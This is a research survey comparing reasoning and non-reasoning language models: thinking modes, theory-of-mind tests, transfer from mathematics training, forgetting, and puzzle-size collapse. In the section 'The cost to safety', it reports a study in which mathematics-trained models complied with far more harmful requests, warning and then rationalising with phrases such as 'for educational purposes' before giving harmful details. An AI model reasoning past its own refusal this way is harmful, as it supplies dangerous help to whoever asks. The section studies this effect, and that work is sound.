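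But the loss depended on the prompt. Thinking raised palindrome accuracy from 91.9% to 95.5% when the prompt had no examples, but lowered it from 89.9% to 81.9% when the prompt had one. The examples presumably showed short answers without working, which may have led the model to do less working itself. This is only a guess, because the published tables don't include the number of thinking tokens Qwen3.6-27B used.

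The study's other comparisons are weaker evidence of what thinking does. Gemma4-31B scored almost the same in both modes, but the log shows zero thinking tokens for it, so it may not have thought in either. But the log also shows zero for GPT-OSS-20B, a reasoning model, on several tasks, so the counts may be faulty. For DeepSeek-R1-32B, the "off" setting only stopped the software from recording the reasoning separately. About 38% of its responses in that setting were unusable, which accounts for much of its apparent improvement with thinking on.

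### Theory of mind

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what other people believe, want or feel. Gong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, compared reasoning and non-reasoning models on three benchmarks of this ability. HiToM uses stories in which people move an object, leave the room and sometimes deceive each other. Its easiest questions ask where the object really is, and its hardest ask what one person thinks a second thinks a third thinks a fourth believes. ToMATO uses conversations, and ToMBench covers a wide range of mental states.

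| Test | Qwen3-8B, off → on | Qwen3-32B, off → on | DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiToM | 55.8 → 48.1 | 58.6 → 68.0 | 69.4 → 54.9 |
| ToMATO | 70.5 → 64.8 | 73.2 → 71.4 | 78.2 → 74.9 |
| ToMBench | 67.4 → 72.9 | 75.4 → 77.5 | 76.3 → 80.1 |

Reasoning helped all three pairs on ToMBench and hurt all three on ToMATO. On HiToM it helped only Qwen3-32B. Of the 240 hardest HiToM questions, Qwen3-32B answered 58 correctly in both modes, 49 only with thinking on and 39 only with thinking off.

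Gong and colleagues conclude that the two modes have complementary strengths and that a model should choose between them for each question. Always choosing the better mode would raise the score on these questions from 45% to 61%. But nobody knows in advance which mode will be right, and some of the disagreement between them may be due to chance. Running the same mode twice with slightly different prompts would show how much. The split of 49 to 39 could also easily arise by chance if the modes were equally good.

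A limit on answer length probably explains part of the harm. The researchers capped output at 2,048 tokens wherever they could adjust the setting. DeepSeek-R1's wrong answers on HiToM clustered at around 8,000 to 10,000 characters, which is roughly where such a cap would cut off English text. Its score also fell to 19.6% on the hardest questions, which need the longest working. Many of these wrong answers may therefore be unfinished.

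Another experiment in the paper supports this reading. When the researchers stopped Qwen3-8B's thinking at 1,500 tokens and made it answer, its HiToM score rose from 48.1% to 70.6%, well above its score with thinking off. The original loss of 7.7 points is therefore weak evidence about whether reasoning helps with theory of mind.

The answer format also mattered. HiToM offers a long list of possible locations, 15 in one example. When Gong and colleagues removed the list, Qwen3-8B's score rose from 48.1% to 62.9% with thinking on and fell from about 56% to 51.0% with thinking off, so thinking now gave an 11.9-point advantage on the same stories. They argue that reasoning models use the options as a shortcut, looking for reasons to support one of them instead of following the story. Going through a long list also uses tokens, so removing it may have let more answers finish within the cap.

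Some of the smaller gaps may be noise. Qwen3-32B with thinking off scored 58.6% on HiToM in the main comparison but 52.5% in a later experiment, where it was the baseline for a step-by-step prompt. The paper does not explain the difference. The step-by-step prompt raised the score to 64.7%, close to the 68.0% the model scored with thinking on.

### Why the gain is sometimes small or negative

Saturation, or the ceiling effect, is the simplest explanation. It fits tasks such as finding a letter in a string, where Qwen3.6-27B already scored 98% with thinking off. But saturation can't explain the results on SuperGPQA, where the Qwen instruct model got 37% of the questions wrong and the thinking model scored only 2.3 points higher. On HMMT, where the instruct model scored slightly lower than on SuperGPQA, the gain was 28.5 points. The odds ratios also differ widely, at 1.1 for SuperGPQA and 4.2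 for HMMT.

Reasoning models may also lose marks by failing to give an answer in the required form. DeepSeek-R1-32B clearly did this on the palindrome task with four examples, where it scored 85.0% and gave almost no wrong answers, but 14.8% of its requests ended in errors that left no usable answer. Formatting does not explain Qwen3.6-27B's losses on the same task, because all its answers were readable. On PatternEval, all 25 models gave poorly presented answers more often with thinking off. Formatting failures therefore explain some bad results, and researchers can detect them by counting unusable answers separately from wrong ones.

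The evidence that models think for too long is harder to interpret. Boizard and colleagues found that longer answers were more often wrong, but hard questions produce both long answers and errors. Accuracy fell substantially when they stopped generation at a fixed length, which ended the response without an answer. Gong and colleagues also stopped the thinking early but made the model give an answer, and accuracy rose. The two results are compatible because the methods differed in this way. In the Boizard study, doubling the maximum length to 32,768 tokens also improved some mathematics scores.

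The best evidence for real overthinking comes from OpenAI's o3. Its HiToM score fell from 83.8% at the lowest effort setting to 69.3% at the highest, while its scores on the other two theory-of-mind tests barely changed. Even this drop could be partly due to the length cap. *Game2Real-Bench* avoided the problem for its Qwen models by allowing about 32,000 tokens, plus 512 more for the answer if a model ran out.

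Missing knowledge best explains the small gains on factual tests. Reasoning can combine facts that a model knows, but it can't supply a fact that the model never learned. The controlled study supports this explanation. Its mathematics questions from the MMLU exam were in a group that improved clearly with reasoning, while its miscellaneous questions from the same exam were in the group with small or inconsistent gains. The explanation also fits the failures in Block Counting, where the missing information was visual.

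Knowledge questions can still leave some room for reasoning, since many require a calculation or a choice between plausible options. Nyandwi and colleagues measured how often small models reached the right answer despite at least one detected flaw in their working:

| Test | Thinking models | Instruct models |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 40.8% | 17.8% |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge across many fields) | 16.8% | 6.3% |
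| VisualPuzzles | 23.0% | 8.4% |
| MMMU (knowledge questions with images) | 32.9% | 33.8% |
| LogiQA2 (logic) | 11.1% | 24.5% |

The first three rows, which include one knowledge test, suggest that thinking models are better at recovering from mistakes. Nyandwi and colleagues attribute the reversal on LogiQA2 to questions that a model can answer by quickly recognising a logical pattern. However, they count a "lucky guess", a correct answer reached by wrong reasoning, as a flaw. Every lucky guess therefore counts as a recovery, so a model can score well on this measure in a multiple-choice test without correcting any mistakes.

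## Does training on mathematics and code help in other subjects?

Training a model on mathematics tends to improve its programming, and vice versa. Both often help with science questions that take several steps. Gains in law, finance and medicine are rarer. Some training also makes a model worse at things it could do before, which researchers call forgetting.

Researchers mainly disagree about how the training method affects transfer. Some find that reinforcement learning transfers to other subjects, while supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions causes forgetting. Others find that fine-tuning also transfers if it runs long enough, the solutions are good and the model is strong.

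### Two training methods, one set of problems

Huan and colleagues trained three versions of Qwen3-14B-Base using only about 47,000 mathematics problems. They trained one with reinforcement learning and the other two, "think" and "no-think", to imitate correct answers from Qwen3-32B.

The reinforcement learning and think versions improved by similar amounts in mathematics. On the 2024 AIME they scored 55.7% and 52.0%, up from 13.0%. Their results elsewhere were much less alike:

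| Test | Base | Imitation, no-think | Imitation, think | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 23.5 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 42.6 | 48.7 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 69.3 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| IFEval (following exact instructions) | 69.2 | 41.4 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| CoQA (reading) | 10.0 | 5.3 | 1.7 | 28.2 |
| HaluEval (spotting false statements) | 35.7 | 3.3 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

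Reinforcement learning raised the programming score by 10.9 points and left instruction following almost unchanged. The think version lost 7.8 points in programming and 26.9 in instruction following. The huge planning gains probably arose largely because the grading program could now read the answers.

Grading errors may also explain some of the apparent forgetting. HaluEval asks yes-or-no questions, so guessing would score about 50%, and a score of 2.3% suggests that the grading program couldn't find most of the answers. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, fine-tuned the same base model on similar data, and its HaluEval score rose from 54.7% to 76.0% after one pass through the data. The loss on IFEval is more credible because they also found a loss on that test.

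Huan and colleagues also audited more than 20 released models and reported Transferability Indices for 15 of them. On tasks that need little reasoning, the index was negative for all nine fine-tuned models and positive for five of the six trained by reinforcement learning. On other reasoning tasks, the two groups' indices overlapped.

But the groups started from different kinds of models. Seven of the nine fine-tuned models were already instruction-tuned and could lose instruction-following skills, while all six reinforcement-trained models started as raw base models and had much room to improve. One pair avoids this problem because both models started from Qwen3-14B-Base and trained on the same 232,000 examples from many subjects. The index was −56.6% for the fine-tuned model and +38.9% for the reinforcement-trained one.

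### How far training moves a model

Huan and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning transfers better because it changes the model less. They measured the change inside the model in three steps:

1. Give the same questions to the model before and after training, and record the numbers that each layer computes.
2. Use principal component analysis (PCA) to reduce those numbers to two coordinates, along the directions in which they vary most.
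3. Average the coordinates over all layers, and measure the distance between the averages before and after training.

| Version | Mathematics | Other reasoning | Tasks needing little reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 8.5 | 3.5 | 36.9 |
| Imitation, think | 19.2 | 6.7 | 38.2 |
| Imitation, no-think | 21.4 | 10.9 | 113.7 |

Reinforcement learning shifted the model least in every column. In the last column, however, the size of the shift doesn't match how much the model forgot. The think version shifted about as far as the reinforcement-trained one but scored 28 points lower on IFEval. The no-think version shifted three times as far as the think version and scored about the same. A small shift on this measure therefore doesn't guarantee that a model has kept its abilities.

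The second measure compares the probabilities that the two models assign to the next token. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two sets of probabilities $P$ and $Q$ is

$$\text{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_t P(t)\,\ln\frac{P(t)}{Q(t)}$$

The divergence between two models is zero if they are identical. If one model gives two tokens a 50% probability each, a second model that gives them 60% and 40% has a divergence from the first of about 0.02, and one that gives them 86% and 14% has a divergence of about 0.29. On IFEval, the divergence from the base model was 0.019 for the reinforcement-trained model and 0.283 for the no-think model.

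In one example, the models had to write a resignation email with the title in double angle brackets. The reinforcement-trained model's email had 14 tokens whose rank differed from the base model's ranking of likely tokens, while the fine-tuned model's response had 158. Those 158 included "Hmm" and many instances of "Wait", which suggests that the model was applying patterns from mathematical training to a task that didn't need them. The count also depends on length, since a response with long working has more tokens that can change rank.

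Reinforcement learning produces smaller changes partly because the model trains on its own responses, which is called on-policy training. In the 2026 conference version of the study, Huan and colleagues therefore revise their explanation and attribute transfer to on-policy training, whether the feedback comes from rewards or from supervised learning.

*Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) supports this with experiments on on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes the responses and a teacher model corrects them token by token. Students trained only on programming or science questions generally improved at mathematics. The choice of teacher mattered more than the subject of the questions. The students were already distilled reasoning models, though, so these experiments don't show that the method can teach reasoning from scratch.

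### Gains inside and outside the training subjects

Reinforcement learning looks less successful in the study by Hu and colleagues. Their 16 benchmarks covered mathematics, programming, law, finance, medicine and fact-checking. On average, the 18 trained models scored 2.87 points higher than their starting models in the subjects they had trained on and 3.19 points lower in other subjects.

These averages say little about how a model first learns to reason, because eight of the starting models could already do so. Separating those eight from the rest gives:

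| Starting model | Number | Change in training subjects | Change in other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled from DeepSeek-R1, or Qwen3-14B | 8 | +0.9 | −2.5 |
| Others | 10 | +4.5 | −3.8 |

If the first group's earlier reasoning training had already helped in law or medicine, both models in each pair would have that benefit, and the comparison would not show it.

A few extreme results also affect the averages. Three of the 18 models lost between 23 and 28 points outside their training subjects, while the other 15 gained an average of 1.3 points. The median change for all 18 is a loss of 2.5 points, so a typical model did get somewhat worse. Two of the extreme results came from one training recipe, Absolute Zero Reasoner, whose 7-billion-parameter model lost 23.3 points outside programming and whose 14-billion-parameter model gained 24.3.

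Some scores outside mathematics and programming are hard to interpret. For example, Hu and colleagues cite a finance model whose score on PubMedQA, a medical test, fell from 3.26% to 1.28%. The answer to each question is yes, no or maybe, so guessing would score far higher than either figure. Both versions of the model were probably failing to give answers that the scoring program could read.

### One small model, three subjects

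To remove differences between training recipes, Hu and colleagues trained three copies of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B themselves, using reinforcement learning on 40,000 problems from a different area for each copy. The third area, "knowledge-intensive reasoning", covered many subjects but excluded mathematics, programming and simple recall questions.

| Trained on | Mathematics tests | Programming tests | Law, finance, medicine and fact-checking |
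|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Improved | Improved | Got worse |
| Programming | Weaker, less consistent transfer | Improved | Got worse |
| Knowledge-intensive reasoning | Improved | No noticeable loss | Got worse |

Some researchers conclude that gains transfer when two areas involve similar reasoning. Mathematics and programming both use fixed rules and definite steps, while a legal question may require a judgement about a long and ambiguous document.

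The bottom-right cell complicates this conclusion, because even training on knowledge-intensive problems lowered scores on knowledge-intensive tests. Hu and colleagues suggest that these subjects have too little in common for training on one to help with another. This small model may also have known too little law and medicine for any reasoning practice to help. If so, its results are weak evidence that mathematics training cannot help in these subjects.

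A variation on the experiment suggests that the starting model matters. When Hu and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model, on the mathematics problems, it gained 6.5 points in mathematics and 1.4 elsewhere, both statistically significant. The distilled model had gained 3.1 points in mathematics and lost 1.8 elsewhere. Hu and colleagues stress that the gap between mathematics and other subjects was about 5 points in both cases, but the Llama model's improvement outside mathematics also matters for the question of transfer. The models also differ in size and family, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of prior reasoning training.

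Other results are similarly mixed. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) found only marginal gains in programming and science after reinforcement learning on mathematics, and larger models got worse at Zebra puzzles. *When Domains Interact* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on four areas separately. Training on any of them raised the model's MATH500 score by about 20 points, but its logic and puzzle scores improved mainly after training on logic and puzzles. The similar MATH500 gains resemble the effect of random rewards on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, so they may come partly from the model making better use of what it already knew.

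### Longer training on worked solutions

Ren and colleagues dispute the claim that fine-tuning on worked solutions fails to transfer. Their standard experiment used 20,480 mathematics problems with long, correct solutions written by Qwen3-32B. Qwen3-14B-Base went through the set eight times, or 640 updates in total. The average scores from three runs were:

| Test | Base | 20 updates | 80 updates (one pass) | 160 updates | 640 updates |
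|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 77.8 | 68.2 | 90.6 | 93.4 | 95.3 |
| LiveCodeBench | 37.5 | 15.5 | 42.0 | 48.2 | 54.5 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 41.8 | 29.3 | 46.1 | 51.7 | 63.4 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 61.8 | 40.8 | 71.5 | 72.8 | 74.2 |
| IFEval | 64.2 | 35.6 | 58.2 | 61.7 | 68.4 |

Scores fell sharply at first, then recovered and passed the base model's. Answer length helps explain the dip. On GPQA-Diamond, the average answer grew from about 1,000 tokens to 23,000 after 20 updates, then shrank to 9,000 by the end. The limit was 32,768 tokens, so many early answers probably never finished. On one geometry problem, the model after 40 updates repeatedly wrote that it was stuck but didn't change its approach, and it ran out of tokens. The fully trained model made an arithmetic mistake, found it by solving the problem a second way, and corrected it.

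This pattern can explain only some of the forgetting that Huan and colleagues found. They fine-tuned for about 140 updates, though with larger batches. At a similar point in the longer experiment, the IFEval score was still below its starting value, so stopping early could explain that loss. But the programming score had already risen more than 10 points above the base model's, whereas Huan and colleagues recorded a fall. Something else, perhaps the choice of problems or the testing software, must explain the difference in programming.

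Repetition mattered more than the number of updates. With 640 updates and small batches, eight passes through 2,500 examples gave 59.9% on GPQA-Diamond, while one pass through 20,000 examples gave 46.8%. But too much training eventually hurt, and 16 passes at a high, constant learning rate lowered scores in most subjects, including mathematics.

### What the solutions contain

Ren and colleagues then kept the training schedule and changed the data. The table shows the results for Qwen3-14B-Base:

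| Training data | 2024 AIME | LiveCodeBench | GPQA-Diamond | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7 | 37.5 | 41.8 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics, long working | 66.0 | 55.1 | 63.3 | 68.9 |
| Same mathematics answers, thinking removed | 17.0 | 40.3 | 48.3 | 71.7 |
| Same questions, short human solutions of mixed quality | 14.0 | 20.4 | 38.4 | 52.8 |
| Countdown, long working | 41.7 | 43.8 | 53.0 | 61.3 |
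| Programming, long working | 60.3 | 66.9 | 62.5 | 73.7 |

Training on long worked solutions to programming problems improved AIME scores almost as much as training on long worked solutions to mathematics problems. Training on poor human-written solutions nearly halved the programming score, so researchers who used such data could easily conclude that fine-tuning causes forgetting.

In the game Countdown, the player combines given numbers to reach a target, such as making 46 from 3, 7 and 25 as 3 × 7 + 25. The game needs only basic arithmetic, but its worked solutions involve trying combinations, abandoning them and checking results. Training on these solutions raised the AIME score by 27 points, compared with 2 points for training on mathematics answers without the thinking. This is strong evidence that a model can learn a way of working from one task and use it on another. But the solutions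 came from a strong reasoning model, and Qwen's pretraining may have prepared it to use that style, so the game may explain only part of the gain.

In an earlier study, *Does Learning Mathematical Problem-Solving Generalize to Broader Reasoning?*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) found a similar contrast between short and long solutions. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B on a mixture of short mathematics solutions and general conversation. The model scored 72.4% on GSM8K word problems, up from 40.7% when trained on conversation alone, but did worse on six of eight general reasoning tests. LIMO, a 32-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on 817 mathematics problems with long solutions, scored a relative 10.2% higher than its starting model on GPQA and 11.8% higher on LogiQA. The two models differ greatly in size, so the comparison by Ren and colleagues is better evidence that the long solutions make the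 difference.

### Weak and strong models

The same long mathematics solutions had very different effects on models of different sizes:

| Qwen3 base model | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 58.9 → 56.2 | 9.1 → 7.0 | 14.3 → 9.4 |
| 4B | 70.8 → 86.2 | 20.6 → 24.4 | 14.6 → 37.9 |
| 8B | 76.8 → 90.1 | 29.1 → 31.0 | 37.5 → 48.5 |
| 14B | 77.8 → 95.1 | 37.5 → 55.1 | 41.8 → 63.3 |

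Ren and colleagues argue that weak models copy the length of the training solutions without learning the method. On one problem, the 1.7B model found the right candidates early, then repeated "Let me check 17, 53, 71" dozens of times until it reached the token limit. Its programming answers averaged about 29,000 tokens even at the end of training. The training still raised its MMLU-Pro score from 22.0% to 33.7%. The 4B model's large GPQA gain is less impressive than it looks, because its starting score was below the 25% expected from guessing.

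A model's strength depends on its pretraining as well as its size. InternLM2.5-20B is larger than Qwen3-14B but weaker at mathematics, and training it on Countdown raised its MATH500 score by less than one point.

A stronger model can transfer more in absolute terms even as the difference between its gains in familiar and unfamiliar subjects widens. In the fine-tuning experiments, moving from the 1.7B model to the 14B model turned a 2-point loss in programming into an 18-point gain, while the gain on the AIME rose from roughly zero to 51 points. These results can therefore be consistent with those of Hu and colleagues, who report that larger models don't generalise better but measured the difference between gains inside and outside the training subjects.

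### The cost to safety

Training that transferred successfully to other subjects also made a model much more likely to comply with harmful requests. Ren and colleagues gave their models 300 such requests and had GPT-4.1 judge the responses. Qwen3-14B-Base complied fully with 20.0% of them before training and 53.7% after training on long mathematics solutions. When it was trained on the same answers without the thinking, the figure was 23.3%.

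The base model often gave a short refusal. The trained model would start with a warning, justify continuing with a phrase such as "for educational purposes", and then provide the harmful details. An automated search for such phrases found this behaviour in 6.3% of the base model's responses and 67.3% of the trained model's. Ren and colleagues suggest that the trained model had learned to persist when it met an obstacle, and that it treated its own refusal as an obstacle.

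The program's count is rough because longer reasoning gives it more phrases to match, but the rise in compliance doesn't depend on that count. All the models in the experiment started from base models without the safety training a developer would normally add, so the results show what mathematics training can do to a model's refusals but not how a finished product would behave.

### Practice in abstract logic

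If a way of working can transfer, training on logic alone might help with real subjects. Cao, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Reasoning Paradigms Induce Out-of-Domain Generalization in Language Models*, tested this with three kinds of artificial problem that need no knowledge of the world:

- In deduction, the model finds true-or-false values that satisfy a formula. For "A or B, and not A", the answer is that A is false and B is true.
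- In induction, it predicts the next number in a sequence.
- In abduction, it works backwards from a goal to the facts that would make the goal true.

Researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B on worked solutions from larger instruction-tuned models, then tested both models on detective puzzles, everyday explanations, logic in ordinary language and claims from Twitter and Wikipedia. The largest gain on these realistic tasks was 14.6 points.

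Training on deduction gave the best average scores, 70.1% for Qwen and 58.7% for Llama. Training on a mixture of all three kinds of reasoning gave 69.0% and 56.1%, lower than training on any single kind. These differences are small, and each figure is the best result from several training methods, so the ranking is uncertain.

The teacher model behind the best results, Llama-3.3-70B, solved only 33% of the deduction test problems, and Cao and colleagues did not remove its wrong solutions from the training data. The student models may therefore have learned the form of an argument, or simply how to present an answer, more than correct logic. By contrast, Ren and colleagues found that poor solutions do broad damage, but the ones in their experiment were short and often skipped steps.

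### Does reinforcement learning cause the transfer?

The experiments don't support a general rule that reinforcement learning transfers to other subjects and fine-tuning doesn't. Ren and colleagues compared the two on the same questions with the same number of updates, and fine-tuning won on all five reasoning tests. On LiveCodeBench, for example, fine-tuning scored 55.1% and reinforcement learning 44.0%. But their reinforcement learning was unusually weak. It reached only 19.7% on the 2024 AIME, while Huan and colleagues reached 55.7% with reinforcement learning from the same base model. In each study, the less successful method did worse than it has in other researchers' work.

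The evidence better supports a narrower claim, that reinforcement learning usually causes less forgetting than fine-tuning. Even the models from the weak reinforcement learning runs scored slightly higher on IFEval than the base model. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) likewise found that models kept a more even mix of skills after reinforcement learning on mathematics than after fine-tuning, though they gained little outside mathematics.

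There are exceptions. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT on mathematics problems from the collection that Huan and colleagues had used. Reinforcement learning improved both models at mathematics, but on many other tests one model got better and the other got worse. Fine-tuning on Qwen3-32B's solutions lowered Gemma's scores on every test outside mathematics but raised Qwen3-14B-Base's scores on some. Solutions from a closely related model may be easier to learn from, but Gemma was also already instruction-tuned, so it had more to forget.

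### Similar subjects or similar methods?

The topic of a mathematics problem doesn't determine the method needed to solve it. *Mathematical Transfer in LLMs Follows Reasoning Approach More Than Topic* (2026) fine-tuned five base models on mathematics problems that matched the test problems in either topic or method. Matching the method worked better in all 40 comparisons, even though the topic-matched problems looked more like the test problems.

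Training on logic puzzles can also improve mathematics. In *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026) further trained a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on logic puzzles only. The share of very hard mathematics problems it solved at least once in 32 attempts rose from 16% to 36%. Ordinary reinforcement learning suppressed useful steps such as forming a hypothesis and backtracking, and restoring them accounted for 7 points of the 20-point gain. The starting model came from the Olmo 3 Instruct line, which had already learned from long reasoning, so the puzzles may have revived mathematical skills instead of creating them.

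Cheng and colleagues offer an explanation that allows for both transfer and forgetting. In their simplified model, a language model first chooses a strategy $z$ and then carries it out. After training on problems $x_1, \dots, x_n$, its chance of choosing that strategy on a new problem $x'$ is

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(z \mid x') \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{old}}(z \mid x') \prod_{i=1}^{n} \left[\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(z \mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(z \mid x_i)}\right]^{c_i}$$

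where $c_i$ measures how closely the model's internal representation of the new problem overlaps with that of training problem $x_i$.

Suppose a model has two strategies, using a formula and listing every case. Training on one problem raises its use of the formula there from 40% to 80%. On a new problem, with an overlap of 0.5, its use of the formula rises from 40% to 62%. Training has helped if the formula is right for the new problem. If only listing cases works, the model's chance of choosing the right strategy has fallen from 60% to 38%.

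Their data partly fit this account. On 240 questions, Qwen3-14B-Base used an average of 3.24 different strategies per question before reinforcement learning on mathematics and 2.66 afterwards, with equal numbers of responses compared. However, 12.7% of the trained model's responses used a strategy that hadn't appeared in 16 attempts by the base model. Sixteen attempts are too few to tell whether those strategies were new or just rare before training. The formula also assumes that the model's representation of problems stays fixed during training, which training doesn't guarantee.

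If the account is broadly right, a task's subject is a poor guide to whether mathematics training will help with it. Predicting that requires knowing which strategies work on the task, which may be impossible to know in advance when the task is unfamiliar.

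## What happens on puzzles that are new or harder than the training problems?

Reasoning-tuned models can usually solve larger puzzles than comparable instruction-tuned models, but beyond a certain size both fail. In small experiments, training on easy problems helped with somewhat harder ones of the same type. It helped much less with problems that combined two skills, and hardly at all with problems that needed a new strategy. These results come from tests in which a model sees the whole problem and answers once, without feedback.

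### Four puzzles of increasing size

The best-known test of this kind came from Apple in June 2025. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking on and off, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3. They used four puzzles that they could enlarge without changing the rules:

- In Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks to another peg, one at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one.
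- In Checker Jumping, red and blue checkers swap sides along a line with one empty space.
- In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.
- In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks into a given order.

Each model attempted each size 25 times, with up to 64,000 tokens per attempt. A simulator checked every move, and one illegal move meant failure.

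On small puzzles, the non-thinking models did as well as the thinking ones or better, and used fewer tokens. On medium-sized puzzles, the thinking models did better. On large ones, both scored close to zero, though the thinking models' scores fell that low only at larger sizes. DeepSeek-R1 solved the eight-disk tower in 18.2% of attempts but failed at nine disks. Shojaee and colleagues call this a collapse and see it as a limit on how far the models' reasoning generalises. They also report that the models wrote less as the puzzles approached the size at which they collapsed, despite having plenty of tokens left, and that putting the solution algorithm in the prompt didn't help.

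Ceiling and floor effects would produce much of this pattern even if thinking multiplied the odds of success equally at every puzzle size. They can't explain why thinking lowered scores on some small puzzles.

### The length of a Tower of Hanoi solution

To move the largest of $n$ disks, a player must first move the other $n-1$ out of the way, and afterwards move them back on top. If $M_n$ is the number of moves, then

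$$M_n = 2M_{n-1} + 1, \qquad M_1 = 1, \qquad \text{so} \quad M_n = 2^n - 1$$

Each extra disk roughly doubles the length of the answer. *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply that credits Claude Opus with most of the writing, estimates that each move takes about 10 tokens. The table uses that figure and also shows the chance of listing every move correctly if each has an independent 1% or 0.1% risk of error.

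| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the list | Perfect list, 1% risk | Perfect list, 0.1% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 73% | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 8% | 77% |
| 9 | 511 | 5,110 | 0.6% | 60% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | about 0 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | about 0 | 2% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | about 0 | about 0 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | about 0 | about 0 |

A limit of 64,000 tokens is enough to write out a Tower of Hanoi solution for 12 disks but not for 13, so failures on larger towers don't measure reasoning. Shojaee and colleagues dropped towers of more than 12 disks when they revised their paper in November 2025.

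The token limit can't explain a collapse at eight or nine disks, where the list of moves takes only a few thousand tokens. Lawsen accepts this and suggests that models stop early because they predict that the answer will be too long. In a replication that Lawsen cites, one model wrote that it would stop to keep the answer short. But Shojaee and colleagues found that the models made illegal moves, typically around move 40 or 50 of the 255 needed for eight disks and around move 100 of the 1,023 needed for ten.

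Occasional mistakes fit these results better. If each move has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of a list of moves with no mistakes drops from 73% at five disks to 8% at eight, and the first mistake in a long list comes around move 100 on average, so even a model that had learned the method perfectly would still seem to collapse.

Shojaee and colleagues tried to rule out random sampling as the cause by running DeepSeek-R1 at temperature zero, so that it always chose the most likely token. It still collapsed, but the most likely token can still be wrong. In Blocks World, DeepSeek-R1 collapsed at four blocks at temperature zero, whereas with sampling it solved the four-block puzzle in 44.1% of attempts and didn't collapse until 30 blocks. Each size was a single fixed puzzle, so a run at temperature zero amounts to little more than one attempt, and the exact point of collapse means little.

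In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to solve the Tower of Hanoi a few moves at a time, starting each request from the current position. The model still began to fail at around eight disks, in ten trials per size. This is further evidence that a limit on output length doesn't explain the failures. Occasional slips still could, because one wrong move in any request ended the trial.

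Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, studied how such slips build up. They asked three reasoning models for the first $c$ moves of a ten-disk solution. They numbered the disks at random so that a memorised solution wouldn't work, and they supplied a simple rule for choosing each move. Accuracy still fell as $c$ grew. Their explanation is that attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens, is slightly imprecise, and that the imprecision adds up until it tips the model into a wrong token. In a simple case of their formula, the accuracy is

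$$a(c) = 1 - e^{-1/(rc^2)}$$

where $r$ is a noise rate. If $r$ is 0.0001, accuracy is almost 100% for 30 moves, 63% for 100 and 11% for 300.

The general formula has two adjustable numbers and fitted the results on most of the eight tasks tested, including multiplication and reversing a list. It didn't fit Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on ordinary addition at all until the prompt specified a method. A good fit shows that accuracy can fall steeply without a sudden loss of the ability to reason, but it doesn't prove that attention causes the errors, since other kinds of accumulating error could produce a similar curve.

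### Impossible and easy river crossings

River Crossing had a more serious flaw. With $N$ pairs and a boat that holds $k$ people, the puzzle has a solution only if $k \geq 4$ or $N \leq 2k-1$. The original study included unsolvable puzzles with six or more pairs and a three-person boat, and marked the models wrong on them. The revised version includes only puzzles with fewer than six pairs. Shojaee and colleagues say their conclusion still stands because most models already failed with three pairs, which takes 11 crossings. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first mistake on that puzzle around the fourth crossing, although it almost always completed the 31 moves of a five-disk Tower of Hanoi.

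Gemini 2.5 Pro had little trouble with three pairs, so not all reasoning models shared that failure. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues found that it could also solve the puzzle for 100 pairs with a boat for four. That version has a simple solution in which two pairs cross, one pair rows back, and the process repeats until everyone is over. This takes 197 crossings and never separates an actor from their agent. Gemini struggled most with four or five pairs in a boat for three, where no such routine works. The number of moves is therefore a poor guide to how hard a puzzle is to work out.

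### Answers written as programs

Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that prints the solution to Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks. The models mostly got it right in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran only a few trials. Shojaee and colleagues object that programs for this puzzle are common in training data, so a model can reproduce one without reasoning.

A later experiment avoids that objection by using randomly generated problems. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (Koplow, Galanti and Poggio, 2026) describes a benchmark in which a model has to work out a hidden rule one term at a time. Each term equals 1 only if its switch is on and three particular bits out of twelve are all 1. The rule outputs 1 if an odd number of its terms equal 1. The model sees the terms found so far and 32 new examples, and must identify the three bits in the next term. To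 do this, it works out what the known terms contribute to each example, cancels that contribution and looks for the three bits that explain the rest. There are 220 possible answers, so a random guess is right 0.5% of the time.

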